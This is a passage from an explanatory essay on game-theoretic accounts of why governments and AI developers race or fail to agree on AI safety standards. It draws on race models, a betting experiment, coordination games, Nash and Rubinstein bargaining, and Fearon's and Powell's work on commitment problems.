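The last result seems to contradict Tan's because it comes from a model in which the leading firm alone determines how far capability is ahead of safety, so that firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Tan's model, as in the RAND example once the rival has accelerated, one player's restraint does not remove the shared loss from a catastrophe. Whether a leading developer could make the world safer by slowing down alone may depend on how close the next developer is.

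In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down until a relentless rival catches up loses only about 1.5 per cent of what it would have earned by racing. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because staying within safe limits then slows growth less. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress builds a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint then survives only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that fears for its security may care more about its lead than a profit-maximizing firm does.

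### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

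Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a risk that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

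These payoffs show how risk changes a game. Two players who always choose safe get half the prize and nine rounds at 1 unit, or 59 each. Two who always choose unsafe get half the prize and nine rounds at 2 units, or 68, multiplied by the chance of not losing it all. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk is above about 13 per cent. For players who stick to one choice throughout, the expected payoffs are:

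| Maximum risk of losing everything | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a 10 per cent risk there is no dilemma, since both players do better if both are unsafe. At 30 per cent, which the experiment did not include, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual safety becomes stable at about 51.5 per cent, and mutual unsafety remains stable until about 92 per cent, so at 60 and 90 per cent they face a trust dilemma. If players had to pick one course and keep to it, then, none of the experiment's three groups would have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

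Players could change course each round, which makes unconditional safety hard to sustain. A player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe opponent wins by half a step at little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that always playing safe is not stable in any of the three groups once such strategies are available. Of the four strategies they compare, only starting safe and then copying the other player is stable at 90 per cent.

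From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the low-risk group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, and participants who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

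The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was imitation. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, players who were ahead were less likely to make an unsafe one, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for their first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, if anything.

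The experiment also cannot show how people respond to a shared catastrophe, because the opponent was unharmed when a winner lost everything. A player could avoid the risk by staying just behind, which would not protect anyone from a global disaster. The results do suggest that people match a rival's recklessness even when they would bear the loss themselves, which fits the trust dilemma at least as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

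### Only one way to cooperate

To explain game theory, Roussel and colleagues describe two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than alone. Meeting at either shop is a stable outcome, but the friends disagree about which is better, which is a dispute over terms. In Roussel and colleagues' own model, however, a country can only pause or race, so there is just one kind of pause to agree on.

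In most race models with two identical players and two actions, the two sides can disagree only about whether to trust each other, because mutual restraint gives them the same payoff. Chicken is an exception because each of its stable outcomes favours one side, but in those outcomes one country holds back while the other accelerates. It does not describe two countries that have both agreed to hold back and are negotiating over how.

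Two countries agreeing to a real pause would have to settle its terms. Freezing both where they stand would suit the leader, while letting the laggard catch up first would suit the laggard. Fudenberg and Koh settle the terms within their main strategy of restraint, in which the follower races until it draws level and the leader at some point slows down to wait for it. The leader might well object to that. The two countries would then be disputing terms, as A and B did with their two drafts, even if they trusted each other completely. If the talks broke down, an observer who knew only the standard race models would blame temptation or mistrust rather than the dispute over terms.

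## The distributional account: many efficient agreements, each favouring someone

According to the distributional account, talks stall because the parties disagree over terms. In this view, several possible agreements would each be better for every party than no agreement, and the parties would keep any of them once they had signed it, but they rank the agreements differently. If they all ranked them the same way, they could sign the one they all preferred.

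### Two good outcomes and no shared favourite

Countries A and B and their two draft rules fit this definition once inspectors and penalties have made cheating unprofitable. Draft 1 sets the threshold by training compute, which suits A, and draft 2 sets it by tested capability, which suits B. Suppose each government writes one of the drafts into its national law, and the rule works only if the two laws match:

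| | B adopts draft 1 | B adopts draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts draft 1 | 6, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A adopts draft 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 6 |

Whichever draft B adopts, A does better by adopting the same one, which gives it 6 or 4, depending on the draft, instead of 2. The same is true of B. Both matching outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and the countries disagree only about which draft to adopt.

Game theorists traditionally call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The two friends with different favourite coffee shops are playing it too. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, notes that the name has fallen out of common use and describes the game as a mixed-motive coordination game. Farrell connects it to the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more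 in how social rules emerge than most economists think. When several rules would work, the stronger party may decide which one everybody follows.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, explained what this means for international institutions. In a prisoner's dilemma, states have to collaborate, each giving up the choice that is best for it individually. Their agreement must define cheating, make it visible and provide for monitoring, as the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did. In the Battle of the Sexes, states only have to coordinate on the same outcome. Pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language speak English, and nobody needs to police this, because pilots who ignored the convention would endanger their own aircraft.

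States also break the two kinds of agreement for different reasons. A state usually cheats on an arms limit in secret, to gain an advantage while others comply. When a state departs from a coordination rule, it acts openly and accepts some loss to itself in order to push the others towards a rule it prefers. Snidal (1985) argued in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* that scholars were wrong to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, because coordination problems have very different properties.

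AI safety standards involve both coordination problems and incentives to cheat. A common format for incident reports mostly requires coordination, since no government gains by sending warnings that others cannot read. A duty to test models before release also creates a temptation to cheat, so the Battle of the Sexes describes the choice between two testing rules only if penalties have already removed that temptation.

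The game can also mislead because it is symmetrical. *International regulatory interaction*, a paper on how states align their regulations, points out that in the usual model both states care equally about reaching a common rule, whereas in practice one may want it much more than the other. If draft 1 gave A 3 points and draft 2 gave it 2.5, A would still prefer either draft to no rule, but it would lose little by walking away.

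### How power settled the rules for global communications

The best-known evidence for the distributional account comes from *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner, 1991). Krasner compared four areas of international communications to see in which ones states had created a regime, meaning a set of principles, rules and procedures that they all accept.

Governments disagreed over radio and television broadcasting, because signals cross borders whether or not the receiving government wants them. The United States and its allies defended the free flow of information, while the Soviet Union and many developing countries claimed a right to control what reached their citizens. Countries with powerful transmitters kept broadcasting, and some of the governments that objected jammed the signals.

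Remote sensing, the use of satellites to observe other countries' land and resources, had no regime either. Many of the observed countries wanted a say in who could collect or distribute the images. But the few countries with these satellites did not need anyone's permission to use them, so they had little reason to accept limits.

The radio spectrum was different because two stations that use the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. States therefore agreed, through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which parts of the spectrum to use for which purposes. Within those limits, a country could claim an unused frequency by using and registering it, which Stein compares to squatters' rights. This system caused little conflict while there were enough frequencies for everyone.

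The first-come, first-served rule suited countries that could build stations and satellites early. In 1971 only the United States and the Soviet Union could put communications satellites into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. According to the economist Harvey Levin, developing countries feared that few positions would be left when their turn came, and that they would have to pay more to use new, higher-frequency bands. Stein adds that for some of them the worst outcome was to be shut out, so they preferred congested airwaves, where a rival might eventually give up, to an orderly system that left them no room.

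These countries had some bargaining power, since each ITU member has one vote and any state can cause interference. A conference with sessions in 1985 and 1988 reserved orbital positions and frequencies for every state and let others use them in the meantime. But these reservations covered only part of the orbit, and the old procedures still applied to the rest.

Telecommunications also had a regime, because an international call needs a connection at both ends. For decades, national monopolies jointly provided the service, and the members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, gave it the exclusive right to run the global commercial satellite system. This arrangement came under pressure in the 1980s, when the United States opened its market to competition and urged other countries to do the same. The American market was too large for them to ignore the change easily.

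Krasner concludes that no regime developed where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, because "stronger states have simply done what they pleased." Regimes developed where power was more equal and states needed to coordinate. When new technology shifted the balance of power, states renegotiated the terms, and their relative bargaining power decided the result.

Power can settle the terms of an agreement by determining who takes part, who sets the procedure and who moves first. Countries with satellites, or with frontier models, can write the rules before anyone else joins. The procedure matters because one vote per country favours the many states without advanced technology, while a unanimity requirement protects the few that have it. Moving first matters because if B passes draft 2 into law and cannot easily repeal it, A gets 4 points by adopting draft 2 as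 well and only 2 otherwise, so it adopts draft 2. Early users of the radio spectrum had the same advantage.

Krasner argues more broadly that scholars of international institutions have paid too much attention to information and monitoring. These help when states are stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, because a new arrangement can then benefit some states without hurting others, which is impossible on the Pareto frontier.

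### What a strong fallback is worth

The mathematician John Nash asked in 1950 how two parties would divide a gain that they could obtain only by agreeing. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the no-agreement outcome. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats the parties alike if their situations are alike, it does not depend on the units each party uses to measure its payoff, and it gives the same answer after the removal of options the parties would not have chosen.

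Suppose A and B can divide 10 points however they like, and each gets 2 if talks fail. If A gets x, B gets 10 − x, and the product of their gains over failed talks is (x − 2)(8 − x). This product is largest when each country gets 5, where it is 9, compared with 8 under either draft. The countries could reach this split by tossing a coin between the drafts, which gives each an expected payoff of 5, or by having the country that gets its preferred draft make a side payment worth 1 point to the other.

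Now suppose A's no-agreement payoff rises to 4, perhaps because it has improved its defences against dangerous models. The product becomes (x − 4)(8 − x), which is largest when x is 6, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. Each country gets its no-agreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. The agreement now adds 4 points instead of 6, so each gains 2. Draft 1 produces this split. Draft 2 would give A no more than it gets without a deal, so A has no reason to accept it.

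The government that worries more about AI gets worse terms, because it expects to be worse off if talks fail. If A's no-agreement payoff goes back to 2, but B comes to see unregulated frontier models as so dangerous that failure is worth 0 to it, the split is again 6 and 4 in A's favour.

Nash's solution is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast. Experiments have found no consistent support for it or for competing solutions, and some participants settle for any simple deal that benefits both sides.

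### How the details of an AI standard divide the gains

Negotiators writing a safety standard divide its benefits indirectly. They argue about definitions, procedures and dates, each of which helps some countries more than others.

Suppose B has more chips, larger training runs and slightly more capable models than A. A's developers release many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The table starts from draft 2 and changes one feature at a time. The numbers are invented. Penalties are again large enough to stop both countries from cheating.

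| Version of the rule | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 2 (capability threshold) | 4 | 6 |
| Draft 1 (compute threshold) | 6 | 4 |
| Draft 2, but open-weight models are exempt | 5 | 4 |
| Draft 2, but B's institute runs all the tests | 3 | 7 |
| Draft 2, but both governments see the full results | 5 | 5 |
| Draft 2, but models released before a baseline date are exempt | 3 | 6.5 |

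Even if both countries wanted a compute threshold, they would have to choose a number. If B's largest training runs use 10²⁶ FLOP and A's use 5 × 10²⁴, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers only B, while one of 10²⁴ covers both.

Exempting open-weight models would spare many of A's developers the cost of testing. But it would also let through some dangerous models, which developers could not recall once people had downloaded them. Those models would harm both countries. In the table, A's savings outweigh its share of the harm, so A gains 1 point overall, while B loses 2.

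The institute that runs the tests learns a lot about the other country's models and can delay their release. Its own country's developers probably know its methods already, while foreign developers have to adapt to them. So B gains if its institute tests everyone's models, and A might insist on a joint body or on testing its own models.

Full test results show what a model can do, where it fails and sometimes how its developer improved it. The country that is behind usually has more to learn from them, so sharing them favours A, which is behind. A country with no frontier developers would also want to see them, since it faces some of the danger and has no models of its own to protect.

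A baseline date determines which models or chips count as already existing. If the rule exempts models released before that date, B can keep selling its most capable ones without testing them, while A has to test the models it builds to catch up. A limit on chip holdings based on each country's current stock would also reward the country that bought early, much as first come, first served did on the airwaves.

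Both countries prefer every version in the table to no agreement. Sharing the results turns draft 2 into an equal split without a side payment. The exemption for open-weight models also gives A 5 points, but it leaves B with only 4, so it is not on the Pareto frontier. A dispute over a detail may therefore be about how to divide the benefits of safety, how much safety to have, or both.

### Four disputes that look similar

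In a zero-sum conflict, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so no agreement can help both. Choosing between drafts 1 and 2 is zero-sum by itself, but choosing between a rule and no rule is not, because either draft adds 6 points to the total. A government might give a speech attacking a rival's proposal whether or not the conflict is zero-sum.

A government may also care about relative gains, or how much it gains compared with its rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states cannot ignore these because a friendly state may later become an enemy. *Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) gives the example of two states that open their microelectronics markets to each other. Both become richer, but one state's firms may take so much of the market that the other state fears for its industrial base.

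Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it cares about the gap. Compared with no agreement, draft 1 gives A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 2. If k is 2, B values draft 1 at 2 − 2 × 2 = −2 and rejects it, and A rejects draft 2 for the same reason. Both would still accept an equal split, which leaves no gap. Concern for relative gains therefore rules out some deals from which both sides would gain. The distributional account does not depend on that concern, because A and B prefer different drafts even if k is zero.

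Robert Powell replied in 1991 that states have reason to worry about relative gains only when a partner could later use its gains against them, for example because it could fight a war without losing too much. That year, Duncan Snidal argued that the concern weakens as the number of states grows, since a state that falls behind one partner may be gaining on others. These replies are less reassuring for frontier AI, where two powers lead and each may expect its rival to turn a technical advantage into a military one. Hasenclever and colleagues add that agreements can narrow the gap, as the trade regime tried to do by giving developing countries preferential treatment.

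Claims about fairness are hard to separate from bargaining, because a government that wants a larger share will usually say that it deserves one. Developing countries that wanted a reserved orbital position could also present it as a matter of justice. Some people care about fairness for its own sake. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse, many refuse a small share even though they then get nothing. One way to tell whether a government is bargaining or objecting on principle is to offer it compensation on another issue. A government bargaining over its share should accept a large enough offer, whereas one that objects on principle may not.

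A rule can benefit a country as a whole and still hurt powerful groups inside it. Compute reporting might make the public safer while exposing the largest developer's plans, and that developer may persuade its legislature to block the rule. The political scientist Robert Putnam described leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with domestic interests. His opening example is the Bonn summit of 1978, which followed proposals for the United States, West Germany and Japan to jointly stimulate their economies after the first oil shock. The governments were divided internally, and the deal helped supporters of each policy overcome their opponents at home. If the conflict is mainly domestic, better terms for the country may achieve nothing unless they benefit the group blocking the agreement.

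### Why not just split the difference?

The main objection to the distributional account is that a dispute over shares should affect the terms of a deal without preventing it. If both sides gain from any of the agreements on offer, they have strong reason to pick one. As Fearon notes, earlier theorists accepted that states face coordination problems but thought cooperation was harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

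A and B might choose different laws if they had to choose at the same moment without talking. The Battle of the Sexes has a third equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random. With the payoffs above, each would pick its own favourite two-thirds of the time, and their laws would differ in five cases out of nine. But governments can talk before they choose, and can keep talking for years.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two parties who take turns making offers while delay reduces the value of a deal. Suppose the 6 points that A and B stand to gain shrink by a tenth with every rejected offer. The country that makes the first offer keeps about 3.2 points and leaves about 2.8 for the other, which accepts at once because it could not do better by waiting. Moving first and being patient are both advantages in this model, but the parties always reach an agreement.

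Krasner's cases do not refute the objection, because none of the four clearly shows a dispute over how to divide the gains preventing a deal that every party wanted. The disputes over spectrum and telecommunications were intense, but states still created regimes, and power influenced the terms. No regime emerged for broadcasting or remote sensing, but the strongest states were already doing what they wanted in those areas, so they may have preferred no agreement to any that the others would have signed.

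## Why a dispute over shares can block a deal both sides want

In Rubinstein's model, A and B agree immediately because each knows what the other will accept and both can trust the terms to last. If either condition fails, two rational governments can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to no agreement.

Political scientists worked out how this happens by studying war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon objects that most explanations of war show why fighting might look attractive but not why the two sides fail to agree on such a split. Similarly, rivalry between the United States and China explains why each wants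 an advantage in AI, but not why they cannot find terms that both prefer to an unrestrained race.

Fearon concludes that hidden information and the inability to make binding promises can each lead rational states to fight. He finds a third explanation, that some issues can't be divided, less convincing. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), this approach to war has replaced the older one in widely used textbooks. Applying it to AI standards is still an analogy, because governments that fail to agree on a testing rule can meet again next month, but they can't undo a war.

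### When neither side knows the other's minimum

Suppose A proposes how to divide 10 points, and B can only accept or refuse. Without a deal, A gets 2 and B gets either 3 or 6. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. B will accept any offer that gives it at least as much as it would get without a deal.

If A offers 6, B always accepts and A keeps 4. If A offers 3, B accepts half the time, so A gets 7 half the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. A therefore offers 3, and talks fail whenever B's minimum is 6. A deal was still possible in that case, because A needs 2 and B needs 6, which leaves 2 of the 10 points to share. A will take this gamble whenever it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will accept 3.

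B could tell A its minimum, but it would say 6 in either case, so A ignores the claim. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, statements that a state loses nothing by making do not change the demand or the risk of war, as long as the state making the demand does not choose it at random. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected some bluster from Russia and gave the warning little weight.

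A state's claim that it needs a large share is more credible if a state willing to accept less would lose too much by bluffing. Holding out for a long time can make the claim credible in this way, as in the war-of-attrition model, where each side waits for the other to give in.

Real talks rarely end after one refusal. Suppose A can keep making offers, and each refusal shrinks what both countries stand to gain by a tenth. If B's minimum is 3, it can refuse the first offer and wait for an offer of 6. The delay would reduce B's gain from that offer from 3 to 2.7, so B will accept nothing below 5.7 now. A's best opening offer is 5.7. If B refuses, A infers that B's minimum is 6 and offers that. The countries always reach a deal, but half the time only after a delay.

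Hidden information may therefore explain slow talks better than it explains permanent failure. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) similarly criticizes using hidden information to explain long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. This criticism is weaker for AI, because governments keep gaining new things to hide as new models are developed.

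A neutral mediator could solve the problem in the first example by always proposing 4 for A and 6 for B, which both would accept. Mediation is less reliable when the parties do not know whether any deal would benefit both. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them. The ranges of possible values overlap, so sometimes the seller values the object more and should keep it. The paper proves that if both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more.

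Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales then fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16 per cent of the potential gains. The result also depends on assumptions about preferences. Garratt and Pycia (2014) relax one of these assumptions in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the parties' preferences too strongly.

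In AI talks, a government may hide how capable its developers' unreleased models are, how much progress they have made on safety, and how worried it is about the risk. Proving such things can mean giving up an advantage. Before going to war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was stronger than Russia believed. Russia had no reason to believe a mere claim, and if Japan had revealed its war plans, they would have been less likely to work. To prove it had a lead or a safety breakthrough, a developer might also have to reveal the methods behind it. Worry about risk is even harder to verify, and a government that admits to it can expect worse terms.

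Two governments could read the same AI test results and still disagree about the danger because the evidence is thin, and exchanging more secrets might not settle the matter. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimates, so any remaining disagreement must come from the limits of their reasoning. Lake and Wan consider doubts about leaders' rationality the main challenge to the bargaining theory of war.

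Better information can also make a deal less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more certain during 1939 that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. In the standard models of hidden information, states that knew everything about each other would always settle, so those models cannot fully explain such a case.

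### When a pause lets the follower catch up

Suppose two countries can share 10 points from AI in each of two periods if they cooperate throughout. One of them has a lead. If it races now, the race destroys 4 of the 20 total points, and the leader gets 15 while the follower gets 1. If they pause instead, the follower catches up and can insist on 6 of the 10 points in the second period, which leaves the leader with 4.

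The follower wants the pause and is willing to give up part of its share to get it. But even if it gave up its whole share in the first period, the leader would get 10 then and 4 later, or 14 in total, which is less than the 15 it gets by racing. So the leader races, and their combined total falls from 20 to 16.

Both countries would do better if the follower took only 4 points in the second period. The leader would get 16 and the follower 4. But after catching up, the follower would gain by demanding 6, so the leader does not believe a promise to take less. This is a commitment problem, which arises when one side cannot credibly promise not to use its future power to reopen a deal.

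Powell found that, in general, cooperation fails in this way only if the shift in power is larger than the surplus from cooperation. The follower can secure 1 point by racing now and 6 after a pause, a shift of 5. Cooperation adds only 4, so there is no deal. If the race destroyed 6 points and left the leader with 13, cooperation would add 6 and the leader would accept the pause.

Unlike secret cheating, a commitment problem can block a deal even if inspectors would catch every violation. In this example, the follower complies fully with the pause and then openly asks for a larger share. Even if it had promised in writing to take less, and everyone saw it break that promise, the leader would no longer be strong enough to enforce it. Fearon makes the same point about wars against rising powers. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, though it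 may not expect the rising state to attack it.

When the leader is only months ahead, the problem is small if the follower will soon catch up and nothing decisive will happen first, but large if a decisive capability seems near. A short lead may be worth little, in which case the leader loses little by giving it up. If racing would bring the leader 12 points and the follower 4, the leader would prefer a pause, which could bring it as much as 14. But a short lead is also easier to lose. A six-month pause would barely affect a three-year lead but could eliminate a four-month one. If the leader expects to reach a decisive capability within those four months, racing may still be worth 15 to it.

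Whether a deal is possible also depends on how much damage a race would do. In Powell's model of preventive war, very patient states fight if the rising state's chance of winning will increase by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the total value that fighting destroys. If a race destroyed a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points would prevent a deal. If it destroyed half, no shift would be large enough to prevent one, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. Governments that expect a race to be disastrous should therefore be able to agree even if a pause changes the balance of power, while those that expect only moderate damage may fail to.

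Gradual shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that also makes them stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they keep adjusting the border and never fight. But a concession that shifts power a lot at once, such as giving up a mountain pass, can cause a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Proposals to share the benefits of AI could run into this problem. A government can hand over AI chips in monthly batches, but a complete set of model weights transfers a capability all at once.

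A deal can also fail because it is expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. Countries that paused AI development might have to keep staff and chips ready in case a rival resumed, and if this were expensive enough, one of them might prefer to race.

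Fearon doubts that fear of a rising power alone caused the First World War. Fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war, but when the crisis began they seem to have hoped Russia would back down. Shifting power may likewise make an AI agreement harder to reach without being the only obstacle.

### Can countries share first place?

Only one country can be the first to build a decisive AI system, and only one can have the final say over a technical standard. If countries cannot split such a prize, a deal might have to leave one side with nothing.

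Fearon thinks truly indivisible issues are rare, because states can take turns, draw lots or trade one issue for another. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have alternated, but that would have violated so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it.

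Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose a race gives the leader a 70 per cent chance of winning and the follower 30 per cent, but destroys a fifth of the prize. The race is worth 56 per cent of the original prize to the leader and 24 per cent to the follower. A lottery with the same odds and no race would be worth 70 and 30 per cent, so both should prefer it. But nobody could force the loser to stand aside while the winner built a technology it might use to dominate the loser.

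The countries might instead agree that whoever arrives first will share the benefits. But the winner would have to keep that promise after becoming much more powerful, which is again the problem of shifting power. Control of a standard is easier to divide. The chair can rotate, each country can test its own models, and the country that gives way on the threshold can choose the baseline date.

Politics can make a divisible issue look indivisible. Powell cites Stacie Goddard's argument that whether territory seems divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain. A government that tells voters that national survival depends on leading in AI may later find it hard to defend sharing that lead.

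### Getting a deal approved at home

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain from having little freedom to make concessions. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) applied this idea to leaders who need approval at home. Putnam's term for the deals that a country's domestic groups would approve is its "win-set". A country with a small win-set can get better terms, but if both countries' win-sets are small, they may not overlap, which would leave no deal that both countries would approve.

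Suppose A and B are again dividing 10 points, and either government would accept anything above 2. If A's legislature insists on at least 6, B can get at most 4 and has good reason to accept. Each government would therefore like its own legislature to be the stubborn one. But if both legislatures insist on at least 6, the two countries need 12 points, so there is no deal.

Governments therefore have reason to exaggerate their difficulties at home, just as B had reason to claim a minimum of 6, and they may also misjudge those difficulties. A leader can sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The US Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, and it approved the Panama Canal treaties in 1978 with one vote to spare. An AI treaty submitted to the Senate would also need two-thirds of the votes, so other governments might hesitate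 to make large concessions for an American signature.

A leader may prefer an outcome that is worse for the country. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a country and racing is worth 8, and whoever holds office gets four-fifths of the gains while the opposition gets the rest. If the deal leaves the government with an even chance of staying in office, its expected share is 5. If racing raises that chance to 90 per cent, its expected share is about 5.9, so it races. This example follows Powell's model of domestic factions. Powell treats this as a commitment problem inside the country, because the opposition would gain from the deal but cannot credibly promise to share enough of that gain once it takes power.

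### When side payments help

Side payments work best when the only obstacle is that an issue is hard to divide, like the choice between drafts 1 and 2. Fearon notes that states have often settled territorial questions with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

Payments are less useful against domestic opposition. A trade concession might win over exporters but not a developer that opposes compute reporting, and industries that would face more imports could start to oppose the deal.

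Hidden information is harder to overcome with payments, because B can exaggerate the payment it needs as easily as it can exaggerate its minimum. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where a buyer and a seller each value a good between 0 and 1, an outsider could subsidize trade so that every worthwhile sale took place, but the subsidy would need to equal the total expected gain from those sales. Linking issues may help more. If A offers B a choice between a looser testing threshold and better access to chips, B's choice reveals something about what it values.

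When power is shifting, the timing of compensation matters. In the two-period example, the leader would accept the pause if the follower gave it all of the first period's points and something else worth more than 1 point, such as a trade concession. The follower would gain by giving anything up to 5. But it would have to do so before it caught up, because a promise to compensate the leader later would be no more credible than a promise to take a smaller share.

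The follower could also limit its own rise. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this reduces the other side's reason to attack. If the follower slowed down enough during the pause that it could later insist on only 4 points, the leader could get up to 16 and would agree. The leader would then have to check that the follower was not secretly closing the gap, so solving the commitment problem this way also requires solving the enforcement problem.

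## How bargaining and enforcement interact, and how to tell which one is blocking a deal

The examples so far have treated bargaining and enforcement separately. A and B argued over drafts only after penalties had made cheating unprofitable, and the ten countries in the free-rider example never argued over what counted as a contribution. Real governments usually face both problems, and they think about enforcement while they bargain. In Fearon's 1998 model, therefore, two countries first bargain over which deal to adopt and then decide whether to keep it.

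### Holding out for a better deal, then keeping it

Suppose cooperation produces 1 point a year for countries A and B to share, and only two deals are possible. Deal x gives A a share of x, and deal y gives A a smaller share, y. B gets the rest in each case, so A prefers x and B prefers y. Each country holds out for its preferred deal until one of them gives way. Until then, A loses c₁ points a year from having no agreement, and B loses c₂. Fearon regards the country with less to lose from delay as the more powerful one on that issue.

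Once they have a deal, the countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under its terms. A country that cheats while its partner complies gets *a* points a year, where *a* is greater than 1 and so exceeds the whole shared gain. The cheating goes unpunished for *D* years, the detection lag. Both countries then stop complying for good and again bear the costs of no agreement.

The discount rate, r, measures how quickly later payoffs lose their value. At a rate of 0.10 a year, a point received next year is worth about 0.9 points today. When r is low, future payoffs matter more to present decisions, which is known as a long shadow of the future. A government's r may be high because it is impatient, because it may soon lose office, or because events may make the deal irrelevant.

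Suppose x = 0.7, y = 0.3, r = 0.10 and each country loses 0.2 a year without a deal. If A gives way now, it gets 0.3 a year indefinitely, which is worth 3 points today. If B gives way, A gets 0.7 a year, worth 7 points, so A gains 4 points by outlasting B. Each year it waits, A forgoes the 0.3 it could already be collecting and loses another 0.2, a total of 0.5 points. Waiting is worthwhile if B gives way at a rate above 12.5 per cent a year (0.5 divided by 4). B's calculation is the same.

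If A knew that B would hold out longer, it would give way immediately. If it knew that B was about to give way, it would wait. A long standoff is therefore possible only if neither country can predict when the other will give way. In equilibrium, each gives way at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Here both do so at 12.5 per cent a year, so the dispute ends at a combined rate of 25 per cent a year and lasts four years on average. The general formula is:

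expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

If r falls to 0.05, the average delay doubles to eight years, because the better deal is now worth 8 points more than the worse one, while a year of waiting still lowers a country's payoff by 0.5. If the deals are closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, the average delay at r = 0.10 is only about 1.7 years. The formula does not apply to the model's other equilibria, in which the countries settle at once because one expects the other never to give way.

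A deal that gives A a share of z is enforceable if:

rD ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)] and ln[(a + c₂)/(a − 1 + z)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first expression comes from comparing A's two options: collecting z every year, or collecting a for D years and then losing c₁ every year. The second comes from the same comparison for B, whose share is 1 − z. Both countries have to comply, so the limit is the smaller of the two. The formula leaves out the harm that cheating does to the victim, because a cheat considers only its own gains and losses.

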